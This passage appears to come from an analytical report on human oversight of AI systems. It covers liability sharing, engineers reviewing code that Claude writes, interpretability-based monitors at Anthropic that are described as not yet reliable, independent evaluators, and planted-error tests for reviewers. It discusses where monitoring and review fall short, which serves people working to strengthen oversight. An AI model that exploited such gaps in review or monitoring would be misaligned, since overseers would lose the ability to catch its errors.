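This no longer holds when users overestimate the AI's accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each error causes €10,000 in damages, the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the user accepts every output. Damages then average €500 per decision. A hospital that believes the error rate is 2% expects to pay only €200, so it may pay up to €300 too much for the AI. If the manufacturer bore half the damages, the hospital would overpay by at most €150. Sharing liability therefore reduces what a manufacturer can gain from misplaced trust. Obidzinski and Oytana find that it can also bring the AI's accuracy closer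 to the best level and, under some conditions, lead users to put in more effort.

These results assume a hypothetical market with one manufacturer and one type of user, both able to pay damages. They are still relevant to user involvement, because if taking part in development makes customers overestimate a product, a manufacturer that bears no liability can profit from inviting them to take part. A hospital that builds its own model is a different case. It is both manufacturer and user, so dividing the damages between the two roles would not change what it owes.

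The EU extended its product liability rules to software in 2024, but the Commission's separate proposal on AI liability was dropped, as Obidzinski and Oytana note.

### Developers who review their own models' work

User involvement is unusually strong at AI companies, where the people who build the models also use them for that work. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the filing for its stock-market listing. According to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), the filing shows that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. Infobae's October 2026 report on the same filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, adds that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

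Time limits how much code engineers can review. Infobae also reports that the code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If an engineer needed one hour to read a day's code in 2024, reading the new amount at the same speed would take more than 45 hours. Engineers must be reading selectively, reading faster, or leaving part of the checking to software. Any of these could be reasonable, depending on which code they skip. The share of code that Claude writes does not show how many of Claude's errors reach a finished product.

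These engineers may be better than anyone else at recognising Claude's mistakes, because they know how the company trains it and have seen earlier versions fail. They also have a large stake in its success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. An engineer therefore has something to lose by slowing the work down to check it. No study has tested whether people who build a model catch more of its errors than equally skilled programmers from elsewhere. The testers who approved so many dangerous commands had not built Claude, so their results do not answer this question.

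Software can take over some of the checking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) describes tools that Anthropic's interpretability team has for translating a model's internal activity into text. The company already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The team deserves credit for setting a limit on its own tools, which is slight evidence that builders can judge their own work soberly. An imperfect monitor can still add a lot if it misses different errors from the engineers. For example, a monitor that reads internal activity might detect a problem in code that looks fine. If the monitor and the engineers mostly miss the same problems, the company's error count will be closer to 160 than to 80.

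Companies can also bring in other people. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead with embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not. These evaluators would be most useful if they could choose what to examine and did not rely on the development team for explanations. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a related approach for companies that follow the EU's code for general-purpose AI. They must assign responsibility for overseeing and owning serious risks, for supporting and monitoring how those risks are managed, and for providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. If a company gave ownership and assurance to different people, some of its reviewers would have less reason to defend the model.

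### Choices and the evidence for them

An organisation that still wants its users to help develop an aid can arrange their work so that it weakens oversight less. Some ways of doing this have much stronger evidence than others.

| Measure | Most relevant evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Involve users in finding failures | The Berlin experiments, where students who had seen an aid miss faults were much better at noticing its next miss | Moderate: a large effect, but in small groups and only for the kind of failure they had seen |
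| Keep some reviewers outside development | The better results that developers report for their own systems, and the arithmetic of shared errors | Weak: no direct comparison of reviewers |
| Test reviewers with known errors | Many experiments that counted how much wrong advice people accepted | Strong for measuring oversight, weak for improving it |
| Retest after updates | None that measured reviewers before and after an update | Very weak: the case rests on reasoning |

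Users' time is best spent finding the decision aid's failures, because this may help them even if the rest of the design work does not. With a sepsis model, they should look for patients it missed as well as false alarms. People who did not find the failures should also help check for them later.

A hospital can keep reviewers out of development without hiring a separate department. If 20 nurses volunteer, it could put ten on the design team and reserve ten for later reviews, ideally by drawing lots. The ten reviewers would then have less say in the model, even if they have useful ideas. A small clinic with three nurses may have too few staff to split this way, and could exchange difficult cases with another clinic instead.

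Tests with known errors need enough cases. If a reviewer accepts eight of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. Judging a whole team is therefore safer than ranking its members. Pairs of reviewers should also see the same errors separately. If each accepts 20 out of 50, both would accept about eight of the same errors by chance, and about 16 under the assumptions of the earlier example. Hard errors fool everyone, so the hospital should compare this overlap with that of pairs who did not work together. The tests should also include correct outputs.

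Such tests work only where people agree on what an error is. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer may still judge the process fair. An evaluator would have to settle that dispute before counting a reviewer's acceptance of the result as an error.

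Retesting has the least evidence behind it, but an update can introduce errors that reviewers don't recognize. Suppose an update cuts the system's error rate from 5% to 2%, so that 200 errors reach the nurse instead of 500. If she knew the old faults but accepts 90% of the new ones, she misses 180 errors, compared with 200 of the 500 before. The hospital then has almost as many missed errors despite a much better model. It could check for this cheaply by running both versions on the same past patients and testing reviewers on the cases where only the new version is wrong.
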